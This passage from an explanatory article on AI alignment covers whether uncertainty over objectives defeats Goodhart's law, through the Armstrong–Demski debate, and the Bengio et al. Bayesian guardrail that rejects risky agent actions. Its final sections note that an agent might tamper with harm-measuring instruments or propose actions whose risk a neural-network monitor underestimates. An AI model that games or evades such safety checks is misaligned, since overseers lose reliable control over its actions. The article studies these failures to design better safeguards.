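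It may be better to ask which goal is right before acting. Someone who knew the answer would take the bold action under A or B and the modest one under C, for an expected value of 8.2. A reliable answer is therefore worth up to 6.2, about three times the expected value of taking the bold action without asking.

### Does uncertainty remove the Goodhart problem?

Armstrong argues that there is no Goodhart problem left if people properly account for all their uncertainty about the objective. In one of his examples, a robot that loses points for running over a baby avoids the baby but crushes the vases, which people also value. To account for this uncertainty, he would tell the robot that the baby is one example of what people value, and that they have probably left others out.

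Treating the objective as uncertain is right when the agent's beliefs are correct, for the same reason that shrinkage under a correct prior removes the optimizer's curse. *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives examples in which each action's score has an error of a different, unknown size. The highest scores mostly come from large errors, so an agent with correct beliefs chooses an action with a moderate score, without needing a separate rule for caution.

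In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski disputes the general claim, arguing that a weighted mixture of imperfect objectives is another imperfect objective. The mixture may be closer to the goal and withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason why it wouldn't eventually fail in the same way. The guarantees for Bayesian learning also tend to require that one of the hypotheses be true. *Embedded Agency*, which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, explains that this is unrealistic because an agent is smaller than the world it belongs to and so can't hold an exact model of it.

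If every hypothesis the system considers is false, its beliefs may never settle, and its estimates can stay too high despite repeated evidence to the contrary. Demski would at least want the system to be calibrated. For example, if options with a predicted value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, the system should learn to lower such predictions. But it can learn this only from cases it has seen, so extreme options would still be a risk.

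Demski also argues that having the true goal among the hypotheses isn't enough. Its probability sets the rate at which the agent will trade it against other goals, but doesn't reserve any share of the resources for it. In the three-goal example, an action ten times as extreme as the bold one would be worth 100, 100 and −300, with an expected value of 20. An agent with a more powerful search would therefore choose it, and do ten times as much damage under goal C. By Demski's rough analysis, a goal is guaranteed some consideration only if its probability is above one half.

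Armstrong answered that this holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. Suppose the manager of the kitchen with ten staff-hours gives a 60% probability to a goal that values only cooking and 40% to one that values only cleaning. If every hour adds the same value, spending all ten hours on cooking gives the highest expected value. If value grows with the logarithm of the hours, the best split is six hours of cooking and four of cleaning. Diminishing returns therefore protect the less likely goal if the manager knows about them.

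In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong gives conditions under which optimising a mixture of candidate goals should be reasonably safe. The agent has to use the whole mixture instead of only the most likely goal, put all the goals on a comparable scale, and model any diminishing returns. The candidates also have to include the ideal goal, with a probability that isn't unduly low, which he thinks is the hardest condition to ensure. A prior that favours simple goals makes this condition harder to meet, because simple candidates are likely to leave out something important.

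Armstrong agrees with Demski that the hypotheses about the goal must include the true one, and he proposes a way to ensure this. He would define the right goal as whatever a specified procedure constructs from people's preferences, so the hypotheses include it by definition. This makes the mathematics consistent, but somebody still has to show that the procedure constructs what people want. Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function.

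Armstrong also argues that even very general knowledge about Goodhart's law is useful. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he writes the true goal as the proxy plus an error. If every possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel and the agent maximises the proxy. But suppose the designer knows that maximising the proxy would be worse than following some default policy. If the proxy is 100 under the default policy and 1,000 when maximised, the error must be more than 900 lower when the proxy is maximised. This rules out many possible errors, and the rest no longer cancel. A commenter objected that the restriction concerns only one policy. The agent could choose a different one with nearly as high a proxy value, and the restriction may provide almost no information about that policy.

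David Manheim partly defends Armstrong. He agrees that uncertainty alone can't fix the regressional and extremal effects, but thinks that mixing several measures can help with the causal effect when there is no opponent. For example, teaching raises both a student's marks and the result of an independent exam, while altering the records raises only the marks. A school that gives weight to both measures because it isn't sure which to trust has more reason to teach. Demski replies that optimising a mixture of measures doesn't generally lead an agent to satisfy all of them. An agent that is unsure whether to make paperclips or staples may make only whichever is easier to produce. Manheim answers that actions that bring about the goal are more likely than others to raise all the measures. He concedes that mixing won't help if the measures are bad enough.

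Other commenters pointed to the value of asking people. Demski accepts that an uncertain agent would ask, but expects some hypotheses to remain that no available evidence can distinguish. In the three-goal example, if nobody can find out whether goal C is right, the agent cannot gain the 6.2 points of potential value, and it takes the bold action.

Both sides accept that correct beliefs would solve the problem and that people don't have them, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. According to *AISC team report*, an agent with estimated beliefs maximises a proxy for the expected value that correct beliefs would give, so Goodhart's law returns at a second level. For example, the bold action beats the modest one only if goal C's probability is below 22.5%. An agent that estimates 20% chooses the bold action, but if the correct figure is 25%, that action has an expected value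 of zero and is the wrong choice. The team's intuition is that adding beliefs about the beliefs doesn't help, because the first set should already contain everything the agent knows.

By 2021, Armstrong himself had written that the problem will always remain if key variables are missing. If an objective includes only economic output and human survival, no mixture of functions of these will make an agent care about happiness. Representing uncertainty can therefore protect against wrong weights on known concerns, but not against leaving a concern out of every hypothesis. Demski thinks that representing uncertainty justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, and sees quantilisers as more suitable because they allow more optimisation as knowledge of the goal improves.

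### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses uncertainty for the more limited purpose of screening actions, rather than finding the best one. A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm could be too high.

The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory τ has a posterior probability P(τ | D) given the data D, and gives a probability h(τ) that the proposed action causes harm. The results assume that one of the theories, τ*, is true and has a prior probability above zero. They also assume that the set of theories is finite or countable, that somebody has specified what counts as harm, and that the computer can calculate the posterior.

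In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The guardrail finds the theory τ′ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. After enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so

P(τ* | D) h(τ*) ≤ P(τ′ | D) h(τ′) ≤ P(τ* | D) h(τ′)

Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′), so the true risk is no higher than the risk under the cautious theory. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

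An agent's own actions usually change what it observes next, so its observations aren't independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list, and

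h(τ*) ≤ highest h(τ) among the theories kept

Suppose three theories were equally likely at the start, and the data have led to these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Highest α that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 0.05 |

The average probability of harm is about 5%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and also gives 5%. But for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017, which brings in the third theory and raises the guardrail's estimate to 60%. With a million equally likely theories at the start, α would have to be below one in 20 million, so almost any theory that still had some support could block an action.

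Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 rounds. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion and ends the game, so the agent's objective conflicts with safety. With very low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did slightly better or slightly worse than using the average probability of harm. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. The experiment therefore confirms that the method can be safe, but gives little evidence that it can also be useful at safe settings.

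The guardrail can partly account for a faulty measurement. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when the instruments record harm. While the instruments work, the data can't distinguish the two theories, and with a low enough α the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the instruments as harm, the guardrail could block the agent's first attempt to tamper with them. Similarly, a chemist could keep the theory that the detector counts by-product, no matter how many readings agree with the theory that it doesn't.

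Several problems must be solved before anyone could use such a guardrail on a powerful system. Nobody has a bound on how often it would reject harmless actions. For realistic theories, exact posteriors and the search for the most cautious plausible theory both require too much computation. Bengio and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate both, and that partial explanations can replace complete theories of the world. Developers would also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.
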